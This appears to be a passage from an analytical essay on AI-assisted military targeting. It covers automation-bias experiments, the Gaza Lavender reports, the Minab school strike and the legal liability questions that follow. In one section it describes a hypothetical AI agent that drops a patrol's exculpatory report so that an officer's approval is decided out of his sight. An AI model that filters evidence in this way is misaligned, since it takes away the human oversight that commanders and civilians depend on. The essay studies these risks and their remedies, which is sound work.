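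Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested people closer to trained officers. They gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. For only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for practice scores and background in AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made little difference to the civilians.

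This is the best evidence so far that military training helps, but it doesn't show that training made the difference. The cadets knew more about AI and were much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the civilians, and statistical adjustment may not remove all the effects of these differences. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, when many more people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. The cadets were students of about 22 who filled in a survey for a little course credit. A major who has approved targets for six months may be more careful than they were, or more used to approving without much thought.

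Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. That figure is probably far too high, because it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. Under the study's design, the cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 of the easier rounds, and the analysis covers 516. So a cadet who was right from the start and kept his answer seems to have been counted as rejecting the advice.

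### Feeling responsible with fewer options

Software can also influence a decision by limiting a person's options. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) recruited 274 people online to supervise an autonomous delivery drone. The drone got into trouble ten times, for instance in bad weather, and each time the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action. The screen showed six actions, but for some participants a simulated AI had greyed out the unsuitable ones, leaving four, two or one. Participants could also reject them all. In the last round every action led to a crash, and the researchers then asked participants how responsible they felt.

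People with one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had understood less and had done less to cause the crash. There was no significant difference between people with two, four and six actions. (The paper is inconsistent about whether people with one action also judged the AI's responsibility differently. The abstract reports no change, but the results include a significant difference from those with six.)

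Decisions improved only in the group given one action, whose members only had to click an answer that was correct in each of the first nine rounds. The people who contributed least therefore got the best results, and Faas and colleagues question whether anyone should require human oversight in such a case. Participants rejected every action they were given in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. An officer who can only approve or refuse a strike has a more meaningful choice, since refusing will often spare the people near the target.

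Feeling responsible is different from being responsible. Suppose planning software evaluates six ways of dealing with an enemy radar, discards four, including jamming, and shows a colonel two ways to bomb it. If he is like the participants in the experiment, he will feel as responsible as if he had seen all six, even though the software had already ruled out everything except bombing. But the participants were not experts and had nothing real at stake, so a colonel who knows about jamming might well notice that it was missing.

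### The Vincennes and Petrov

The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that the ship's Aegis computer system had tracked correctly. Kahn and colleagues believe that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, so they describe the crew as rejecting a machine's advice. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, writes that Aegis misidentified it. Neither account fits Admiral Crowe's review, which describes identifying the type of aircraft as a job for people.

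The Los Angeles Times reported that the crew misread the airliner's speed as well as its altitude, and thought it was flying as fast as a fighter. The newspaper's *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says* explains that the correct figures weren't on the main screen, and an officer had to call them up on a smaller one.

An account quoted in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* suggests another cause of the mistake. Captain Rogers asked about the aircraft by its original track number, 4474, but the computer had given the airliner a new number and reassigned 4474 to an American jet that really was descending. If this account is right, the sailor who answered him read the screen correctly and a confusing design was partly to blame, but the source is much weaker than the official inquiry. The crew of another American ship, the USS Sides, was watching the same airliner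 and judged it non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*.

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he couldn't be sure. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, didn't fully trust the new system, and had no confirmation of the launches from ground radar. He was right, and the usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

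| | Vincennes, 1988 | Petrov, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's data | Correct: the aircraft was climbing | Wrong: five missiles were coming |
| What people expected | An attack, during a gunfight | No attack, or a much larger one |
| What they concluded | The aircraft was attacking | The alarm was false |
| Result | 290 people died | No retaliation |

Petrov's doubt was reasonable under the captain's rule for firing. A surprise attack was already unlikely, a report of only five missiles looked more like a fault than an attack, and a mistaken warning could have helped to start a nuclear war. But the Vincennes's crew also interpreted their screens according to what they expected, and they were wrong. Petrov is famous partly because he was right, and if the missiles had been real, people would remember him for ignoring a correct warning. So these cases don't tell us whether to trust people or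 machines in general.

People can also trust a machine too much in battle. Horowitz and Kahn mention two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries killed three people. The system's identification failures and the crews' established practice of relying on its automatic settings both contributed. More accurate machines may make this problem worse, because an officer who has seen a system get 500 targets right has little reason to check the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies.

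### Target review in Gaza

The Israeli military has used two systems in Gaza to help find targets: the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) for buildings and other objects, and Lavender for people. Accounts conflict over how carefully anyone reviewed the results.

In April 2024 the magazine +972 published testimony from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with militants, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. The officers said they spent only seconds on each target, mostly confirming that it was a man. Fortune could not verify their accounts. Sources also said the military treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision", according to UPI (2024). Ynetnews reports that the military approved extensive use of Lavender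 after an intelligence unit checked a random sample and found it 90% accurate. An officer described constant pressure to provide more targets.

Some of the reported decisions came before any review of a particular person. The Washington Times (2024) reports that, according to two sources, early in the war they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant. International Business Times' *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* describes another system, called "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly helped the military strike men in their family homes. An officer said this was the first option because a home was easier to bomb.

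The IDF (2024), Israel's military, denies that either system selects targets. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and the Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to investigate. Under its rules, an analyst must examine the evidence independently and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the civilian harm expected from that particular attack. In its reply to the Guardian, which had also published the testimony, the IDF denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. A spokesman denied that the IDF automatically approved strikes on any militant when it expected 15 to 20 civilian casualties.

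The IDF and the officers contradict each other about whether Lavender scored people and about the permitted number of deaths. Both could be telling the truth about the quality of review, because the IDF mostly describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. An analyst who glanced at a file for a few seconds might have claimed to have examined it. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders had accepted. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the systems.

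If the officers' account is right, their review could have caught very few mistakes. With 37,000 names and one in ten wrong, the list would have included about 3,700 people who weren't militants. Confirming that a target was a man would have removed the women, but it couldn't have shown whether any of the men were militants.

Knowingly accepting one mistake in ten would be a grave value judgement, but whoever approved the system for use would have made it. An analyst who spent seconds on each name would only have been applying it. The same is true if Kahn and colleagues are right, since commanders would have chosen the acceptable level of confidence before an analyst looked at anyone's file.

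### Judgement hidden in earlier steps

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that AI agents move even more of the judgement to a point before the final approval. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. One early step, data fusion, combines reports from many sensors into a single picture. The agents she discusses are language models connected to tools and a memory, which break a goal into smaller tasks, carry them out, check the results and continue until they classify the goal as met.

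Older software can filter battlefield data only by goals engineers have programmed or trained it to pursue. With an AI agent, a commander could ask which of several lorries might be carrying a hostage. The agent might send a drone for another look, find a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes in images from three cameras, and give a probability for each lorry. Davidovic says it is unclear how far such systems have progressed in practice, but she quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which promises agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

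Such an agent would choose which sensor to believe, how much confidence is enough and when to ask a person. It would also reinterpret the commander's aim as it broke it into tasks, and its record of earlier cases could change how it treated a new one. Davidovic's argument is roughly this:

1. Human judgement in an attack means little unless it helps explain why the army struck this target and not another.
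2. The best explanation usually lies in the aims of the mission and the data that picked out the target.
3. If agents fuse the data, they interpret the aims and select the data.
4. So a person's final approval explains very little, and it doesn't provide the human judgement that most proposed rules for AI weapons require.

She compares the person who approves machine advice to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the suspect was near the murder scene and owns the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves he was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the charge, but an innocent man is on trial because of the officer's omission.

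An invented example shows how this could happen to a military target. An enemy is moving rockets through a town by lorry, and an agent is helping to find them:

| Step | What happens | Value judgement involved |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Drones watch the eastern district more than the western one | Which threats matter most, and whose streets to expose to mistakes |
| Fusion | The agent combines a video with an intercepted call, and drops a patrol's report that the lorry carries water | How much evidence of innocence is enough to raise doubt |
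| Labelling | The software marks the lorry "hostile" if the probability is above 80% | How many wrongful strikes to accept for each missed attack |
| Ranking | The lorry goes above a radar site on the target list | What is most worth destroying |
| Options | The screen offers a strike tonight or tomorrow, but not following the lorry | Whether to accept the risks of waiting |
| Harm estimate | The software counts people in the street, but not those who would lose their water supply | Which harms count |
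| Approval | An officer approves or refuses | Whether the strike is worth the harm shown |

Suppose a lorry is equally likely to be hostile or harmless before any reports come in. A video and an intercepted call are each three times as likely if the lorry is hostile, and together they make the odds that it is hostile 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. A patrol's report is four times as likely if the lorry is harmless, so including it would reduce the odds to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. An officer who requires at least 80% would approve the strike if the agent left out the patrol's report and refuse it if the agent included it. He may think carefully and apply the same values in both cases, but the agent's treatment of one report determines his decision.

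His own judgement still partly determines the outcome, though, because a colleague who required 95% would refuse the strike in both cases. Davidovic's argument also applies to some extent to human staffs, who have always left things out of what they show a commander. But a commander can question an analyst about the patrol, as Ramos could question his snipers. An agent could keep a record of what it dropped, but Davidovic thinks people couldn't check that many choices in real time and another AI would have to do it.

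So her conclusion that approval becomes ineffectual seems too strong, but she is right that an investigator would learn little from the officer's signature about why a strike went wrong. That question arose after the 2026 attack on a school in Minab, Iran. Her argument also reveals a gap in the experiments, which tested whether people follow bad advice about something in front of them, but not whether they notice missing evidence.

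### What might help

The evidence is most encouraging for training, though nobody has shown that it caused the cadets' better results. Being good at the task may also help. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice aircraft right later changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. But practising with a machine could do harm. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes when they worked without it. This suggests that analysts should learn to recognise targets unaided before they use software to find them.

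More time helps only if people can use it to check something. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time. Holbrook's participants could look at the image for as long as they liked before first answering, but most still switched to the robot's answer when it differed from theirs, with no new evidence to check. On the Vincennes, by contrast, a few seconds spent checking the altitude on the smaller screen might have been very useful. Extra time also reduces a main advantage of systems like Maven, which reportedly get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

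The evidence for making people justify their approval is weak. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found designs work best when they make people question and independently verify a machine's output. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. Faas and colleagues asked participants in every group to explain each decision. The answers were coherent, but the study can't show whether explaining helped because it had no comparison group that didn't explain.

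A written reason may also hide the machine's influence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, many participants said they didn't trust a computer's morals. Those who went along with the robot gave their own reasons, such as that fewer deaths were better. They may have been right about their motives, but someone the robot had persuaded could have written the same thing.

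A stricter version would have an analyst record his own estimate before he sees the machine's, which would at least show investigators what he thought. But participants in the aircraft and armed-drone experiments all committed to an answer first, and many abandoned it anyway. An analyst who starts from a list of suggested targets has even less chance to form an independent view.

In the delivery-drone study, people shown six actions did no better than people shown two, but the software had removed only bad options. An officer may benefit much more from seeing a good option that software would have hidden, such as following the lorry, or from seeing the evidence against the software's recommendation. Showing officers these things would directly address Davidovic's worry, but none of these studies tested it.

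Kreps proposes common rules for acting on a system's confidence. For example, armies could act immediately on a high score but require human review for a medium one. This would make armies more consistent, but it would remove the reviewer when the system was confidently wrong. A single cut-off would also apply the same standard to a lorry in the desert and a lorry beside a school, although a mistake would be much worse at the school. Her proposal that every recommendation include a record of its evidence and thresholds seems better, provided the record includes what the system discarded.

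She also suggests giving several units the same inputs during exercises and comparing their responses. Armies could go further and mix false targets into the lists that reviewers see, much as airports test baggage screeners with fake images of weapons. If reviewers approved nearly all the false targets, their commanders would know that the review was not working.

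## Who answers when an AI-assisted attack goes wrong

When review fails and an army attacks the wrong target, investigators must establish who was at fault, and prosecutors must decide whether anyone committed a crime. Armies found this difficult long before they used AI for advice.

### The hospital at Kunduz

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Afghan troops were trying to drive the Taliban out of the city with American help. Soldiers on the ground had radioed a description of a building that the Taliban held. The crew searched for it and found the hospital, which roughly matched the description, according to the Washington Examiner's *Military punishes 16 troops in Afghan hospital attack*. The real target was several hundred metres away.

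The attack killed 42 people. CENTCOM (2016), the US command responsible for the region, released the investigation the following April. Warnings that the hospital was under fire began to reach American officials at about 2:19 a.m. The warnings passed through several levels of command before the officer on the ground stopped the attack at about 2:38. In its summary, CENTCOM concluded that several people had responded inadequately during those 19 minutes.

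JURIST's *US report* (2016) explains that the crew had not completed the required steps to verify the target. Investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but they did not call the attack a war crime, because nobody involved knew that the building was a hospital. KUER (2016) reported that they considered the term "typically reserved for intentional acts".

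The military punished sixteen people, including a two-star general, but court-martialled none of them, according to The Recorder (2016). WTVR's *16 punished for fatal bombing error* (2016) lists the penalties as suspension, removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. These could end a career, but victims might not consider counselling a serious punishment. Zabihullah Niazi, a nurse who lost an eye and an arm in the attack, called his compensation "insulting", according to NPR's *16 U.S. Service Members Disciplined In Mistaken Airstrikes On Afghan Hospital* (2016). The United States paid $3,000 for each person wounded and $6,000 for each person killed.

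General John Nicholson, the new American commander in Afghanistan, went to Kunduz and asked its people for forgiveness. MSF still wanted an independent investigation because the military had investigated itself, according to Stars and Stripes' *16 military personnel punished for deadly hospital airstrike in Afghanistan* (2016).

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The local prosecutor reported 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, while *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) gives a toll of at least 175.

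The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show a wall going up between the school and the base in 2016, and by 2018 the school had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. In 2026 the site still had its old military classification.

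Only part of AI's role is known. US authorities acknowledged using AI to compile and sort targets in the campaign, according to JusticeInfo's *AI, international law, and the Minab test*. The more specific claims come from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who spoke to reporters for the Los Angeles Times article. They said that the school was entered into Maven under its old classification and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

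People had classified the school as a base years earlier. Software allegedly passed that classification along quickly while its users assumed the software was checking it. Nobody has shown that AI mistook the school for a base. Maven reportedly also included Anthropic's language model Claude. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) describes Claude as unlikely to be the main cause, but it dates from March, before the officials described the inquiry.

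These officials also blamed decisions unrelated to software. The administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time to check each one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school, though it is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

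A United Nations fact-finding mission gave a somewhat different account in September. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both accounts could be true, but different people would be responsible under each. An old database entry suggests bad record-keeping, while a report about a commander would mean that somebody had recently considered this building and decided to attack it.

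The American government has not publicly answered for the strike. Within days, two officials told Reuters that US forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). But President Trump said in July that he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. The White House dismissed the UN mission's findings, and the administration had still not directly accepted responsibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

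In March, the Pentagon appointed a general from outside Central Command to investigate the Minab school strike. By October the report had been almost complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The military had still published no findings more than seven months after the strike, though it had published its findings on Kunduz in less than seven months.

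### When a mistake becomes a crime

Suppose that one officer gave the final approval for the strike on the school. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian buildings. Its Article 30 generally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if she means to cause it or is "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Whether the officer is guilty therefore depends on what she was thinking:

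| State of mind | What the officer thinks | Guilty under Article 30? | Guilty if recklessness is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | "This is a school, and I want to hit it" | Yes | Yes |
| Recklessness | "This could well be a school, but I won't check" | Usually not | Yes |
| Negligence | She never wonders, though a recent photograph would have shown her | No | No |
| Reasonable mistake | She checks properly and is still wrong | No | No |

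Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if the accused lacked the required state of mind because of it, even if the mistake was unreasonable. An officer who honestly believes that a school is a barracks does not intend to attack a school, whether the belief came from a paper map or from an AI system such as Maven. Officers could therefore avoid criminal liability for honest mistakes long before militaries used AI. The usual justification is that prison is for people who choose to do wrong, and that soldiers have to act on poor information.

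Lawyers can agree on every fact about an attack and still disagree about whether anyone committed a war crime, because they disagree about whether recklessness is enough. Kumar writes that the Red Cross and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia count reckless attacks on civilians as wilful, but the US military generally uses "willfully" to mean deliberately. The UN mission applied the wider test and called Minab a war crime because the United States had acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026) thinks the attack appears to have broken the rules protecting civilians, but that it would be the war crime of attacking civilians only if someone intentionally directed it at them with the required knowledge.

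An American prosecutor would probably charge a different offence, because US military law has no separate list of war crimes. That law also fits targeting errors badly. A retired military lawyer whom Kumar quotes compares charging them as murder to "forcing a square peg through a round hole". *Minab revisited* (2026), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, describes Article 92 of the military code as a more realistic charge. Article 92 covers culpable neglect of a legal duty, so a prosecutor wouldn't need to prove that anyone meant to hit a school.

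Machine advice can make recklessness harder to prove, because recklessness requires awareness of a risk. An officer holding a map dated 2015 can see that it is old. If software shows her the same information as an undated icon marked "military", she may have no idea that anything needs checking. A decision that would have been reckless is then negligent or innocent, though the danger to civilians is the same. Software could also make recklessness easier to prove. If it showed her the warning "last verified in 2015" and recorded that she dismissed it, a prosecutor would have much better evidence than is available in most war-crimes trials.

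A larger problem appears when an army attacks many targets at once. Suppose a commander approves 1,000 targets, each with an independent 99% chance of being military. (The 99% is invented, and Central Command's real error rate isn't public.) On average ten will be civilian, and the chance that all 1,000 are military is about 0.004%. She can be practically certain that the campaign will hit civilian sites by mistake, yet she can truthfully say of each target that she believed it was military. Because criminal courts try particular attacks, she could accept ten such strikes without intending any of them. Long target lists that people drew up by hand raised the same problem, but software lets an army get through many more targets in a day.

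### Commanders and ministers

The general who commands the officer might be responsible even if he never heard of the school. Under Article 28, a military commander is criminally responsible if:

1. forces under his effective control committed a crime that the court can try;
2. he knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or about to;
3. he did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent it or have it investigated;
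4. the crime resulted from his failure to control them properly.

Prosecutors can prove that a commander "should have known" about a crime much more easily than they can prove intent, but Article 28 applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the software's advice led an officer to make an honest mistake, she committed no crime, so her superiors aren't liable under Article 28 either. A prosecutor can't treat the software as the subordinate instead, because a program can't commit a crime.

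The general could still be guilty through his own acts, for instance if he ordered strikes knowing that his staff had stopped checking them. He may also have duties that a junior officer could not fulfil. Kumar quotes commentators who argue that the obligation to gather information before an attack can extend to the highest levels of command. A general can order information that a captain can't, such as new satellite photographs of a whole country.

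For a civilian superior, such as a defence minister, Article 28 normally requires more. She must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A minister who cuts civilian-protection staff makes mistakes more likely in general, but it would be hard to show that she disregarded a clear sign of any particular crime. (Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, so it is unlikely to try anyone over Minab in any case.)

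Ministers mainly answer to legislatures and voters. In November 2026 the Democrats won control of Congress, and Vice President JD Vance said the Republicans had lost their majority because of the Iran war. The Korea Times' *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war* (2026) reports that one Republican congressman promised to reintroduce articles of impeachment against Hegseth, who called the effort a "sham". Democrats promised to investigate Hegseth's conduct of the war and his dismissal of senior officers.

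This shows that voters can punish leaders for a war, but a national election is a poor way to make anyone answer for an attack on one school. People were also voting on everything else the government had done. And if officials kept to their plan, Americans voted without having seen the Pentagon's report.

### The state

International law can hold a state responsible without finding any individual guilty. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Soldiers' conduct on duty is attributable to their state, whether or not they used software to help them decide.

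The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab did not choose the target, and those who did may not have seen the analyst's note. Perhaps none of them individually did anything terrible. But the United States as a whole had the information and attacked anyway. It had a duty to do "everything feasible" to verify that the building was a military target, and the UN mission found that it had not done so.

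This duty isn't absolute. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual tells forces to act in good faith on the information available at the time, and does not treat every mistaken strike as a failure to take precautions. An American lawyer could argue that a note in a disconnected system was not available to the people planning the attack. That seems a weak excuse for a state, which decides how to connect its own databases. *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) stresses that not every violation of the law of war is a war crime. So even if the excuse fails, the United States could owe reparation without anyone deserving prison.

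Collecting the reparation is the difficult part. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, without admitting liability. That is about $250,000 per person, roughly forty times what the United States paid for a death at Kunduz. Flight 655 may have been a special case, but unlike Iran, the Afghan families had no court to go to.

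Iran would find it much harder to bring the same kind of case over Minab. Its 1989 case relied on civil aviation treaties, which don't cover schools, and on a friendship treaty that the United States has since ended. An Iranian vice president said in November that Iran was pursuing legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*. National courts usually refuse to judge another state's military acts, so they may dismiss these cases.

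### The company that made the software

If a car's brakes fail because of a defect, people injured as a result can often win damages from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of the victims of Flight 655 made a similar claim against companies involved in making the Aegis system, and also sued the American government. A federal appeals court dismissed both claims. Congress had kept the government immune from claims arising out of combat, and the court reasoned that allowing suits against the manufacturers would impose a duty of care that Congress had meant to exclude.

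American contractors have another defence if they built equipment to specifications the government approved and warned the government of dangers it didn't know about. Software complicates this because buyers can configure it and feed it their own data. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told reporters that the government was primarily responsible for the quality of the information in Maven. The Asser Institute notes that planners can choose which data such systems use and that the systems can flag old data. If that is true of Maven, whoever set it up may be responsible for the failure.

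The parents' best argument might be that Palantir failed to warn its customer. Some of the customer's staff thought Maven was checking for stale information, and Palantir might have known they believed this because its employees work alongside them. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that looks for reasons to disqualify a target and has reportedly caught some anomalies. This suggests that such checks were possible before the strike, but not that Palantir had promised them. The immunity for combat is a bigger obstacle for the parents than the questions of what Palantir knew or promised.

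### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest person often takes the blame, even though they had little control over the system. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest person instead protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

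One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who rarely flew by hand at that altitude suddenly had to. They made serious mistakes, but Elish thinks blaming them hides how automation had left them out of practice and then required them to take over at a difficult moment.

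Suppose the officer who approved the Minab strike had 90 seconds to decide, saw only an icon and could not open the file behind it. She would be the obvious person to blame, but if the inquiry ended by reprimanding only her, the people who chose the pace of the campaign, left the databases unconnected and cut the civilian-protection teams would not be held accountable.

Elish's case studies show that this can happen, but not how often. Neither military case fits her pattern neatly. At Kunduz, the penalties reached a two-star general. After the Vincennes, the military punished nobody, and superiors protected the crew. At Minab, the greater danger so far seems to be that nobody will be held responsible. Some operators do deserve part of the blame, such as an officer who ignored a clear warning, even if the system around her was bad.

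### Records, reports and named officers

The Asser Institute recommends that targeting systems log decisions in a form that users can't secretly change. A useful log would show where each piece of information came from, how old it was, what the software recommended and what the officer looked at before approving. This would help investigators tell whether an officer was reckless or was misled by the information on the screen.

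Someone did record the changes at Minab, but the note was in the wrong system, and apparently nobody responsible for the target read it. A log therefore has to trigger a check, for example by blocking a target whenever any database contains an unresolved doubt about it. The log must also be available to people outside the unit that made the mistake, because that unit would prefer not to use it.

Incident reporting could catch mistakes earlier. American pilots can report their own errors to a confidential system that NASA runs, and those who promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules can usually avoid a penalty. An army could run a similar system for near misses, such as the anomalies that Palantir's new checks have found. People who fear a court-martial won't report much, so armies could follow aviation in protecting honest reports but not crimes.

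Reports about actual deaths need a deadline. A draft law in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give a committee its Minab report within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, and in October it still described the investigation as ongoing. A deadline counted from the date of the strike would be harder to evade.

Armies can also name in advance the people who will answer. Naming only the officer who approves the strike would create Elish's crumple zone by regulation. It would be fairer to name someone for each earlier decision as well:

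| What the named officer answers for | What reportedly went wrong at Minab |
|---|---|
| Keeping target records up to date | A note from 2019 never reached the main database |
| Setting up the software and explaining its limits | Staff expected Maven to flag stale information |
| Deciding how many targets to approve per day | The demand for a huge first assault left little time for checks |
| Looking for civilians near targets | No specialist reviewed the site |

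Each officer would need the power to stop or slow the process. An officer who must answer for the records but can't block a target because its file is ten years old is only there to take the blame.

### Paying without proof of fault

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts" in 2016 as a response to autonomous weapons, which might cause terrible harm without anyone intending it. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured can claim damages. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the idea to all armed conflict and argued that states should pay for the civilian harm they cause, even when the attack was lawful. Under her proposal, the parents at Minab would have to prove that an American missile killed their children, but not what anyone at Central Command was thinking or whether Maven was defective. This would avoid nearly all the problems of proof that machine advice creates.

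Payment could also give armies a reason to be careful, but only if the sums are large. Suppose that an extra check on each of 1,000 targets would prevent one strike that kills all 156 people in a school. At the Kunduz rate of $6,000 a death, the army would pay $936,000 in compensation, which is less than the price of one of the missiles. On financial grounds alone, the checks would then be worth making only if they cost less than $936 per target. At the Flight 655 average of $250,000 a death, compensation would be $39 million, which would justify spending up to $39,000 per target on checks.

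This reasoning treats an army like a company, which is only partly right. The treasury would pay, not the general who wanted to move quickly, and he may care much more about saving time than saving money. A government that had to pay for every death might also deny carrying out more of its strikes, and rich states might come to see payment as permission. These are good reasons to keep criminal law alongside war torts, as Crootof intends, but they don't justify leaving a family without compensation because nobody can prove what an officer knew.

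A bigger practical problem with her proposal is that states would have to agree to it, and the ones that bomb other countries most often would pay the most.

### Deterrence, learning and redress

People seem to rely less blindly on machines when they expect to answer for their decisions. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from over-relying on automation. This gives some support to naming officers who will answer for decisions, though the experiment did not test people choosing targets in a war.

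Evidence about whole governments is weaker. In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016), Jo and Simmons found that governments that joined the court went on to intentionally kill fewer civilians, but it is hard to rule out that these countries were already changing when they joined. The finding also concerns deliberate killing, and the threat of prison can't directly deter a mistake that an officer doesn't know she is making, though it may persuade her to check more often.

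Armies sometimes learn from their mistakes, but a new defence minister who disagrees with the changes can undo them. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon punished nobody for the strike but built up teams to prevent such errors. Less than five years later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of those teams. Congress had put a centre for civilian protection into law in 2023, but the law did not prevent the staff cuts. Nobody has shown how many deaths the teams prevented, so it is hard to say how much harm the cuts did.

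Redress is the form of accountability that depends least on proving guilt, but governments have provided it badly. The people wounded in Kunduz received a public explanation, an apology and $3,000 each. The parents in Minab have received no official explanation, although American investigators have reportedly known for months roughly what happened. Mark Esper, defence secretary in Trump's first term, thinks the military should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them. It could do that without deciding whether anyone committed a crime.

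## What states say humans must decide, from weapons to nuclear launch

Apologies and investigations come after people have died, but governments have also tried to agree in advance which decisions a person must make. They have focused mostly on weapons, and much less on decisions to launch a nuclear missile or start a war.

### Three wordings

People in this debate often describe a weapon by whether a human is in, on or out of the "loop". The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about Ukraine, gives the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after someone authorises the attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks without authorisation, but a supervisor can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody authorises or supervises the attack.

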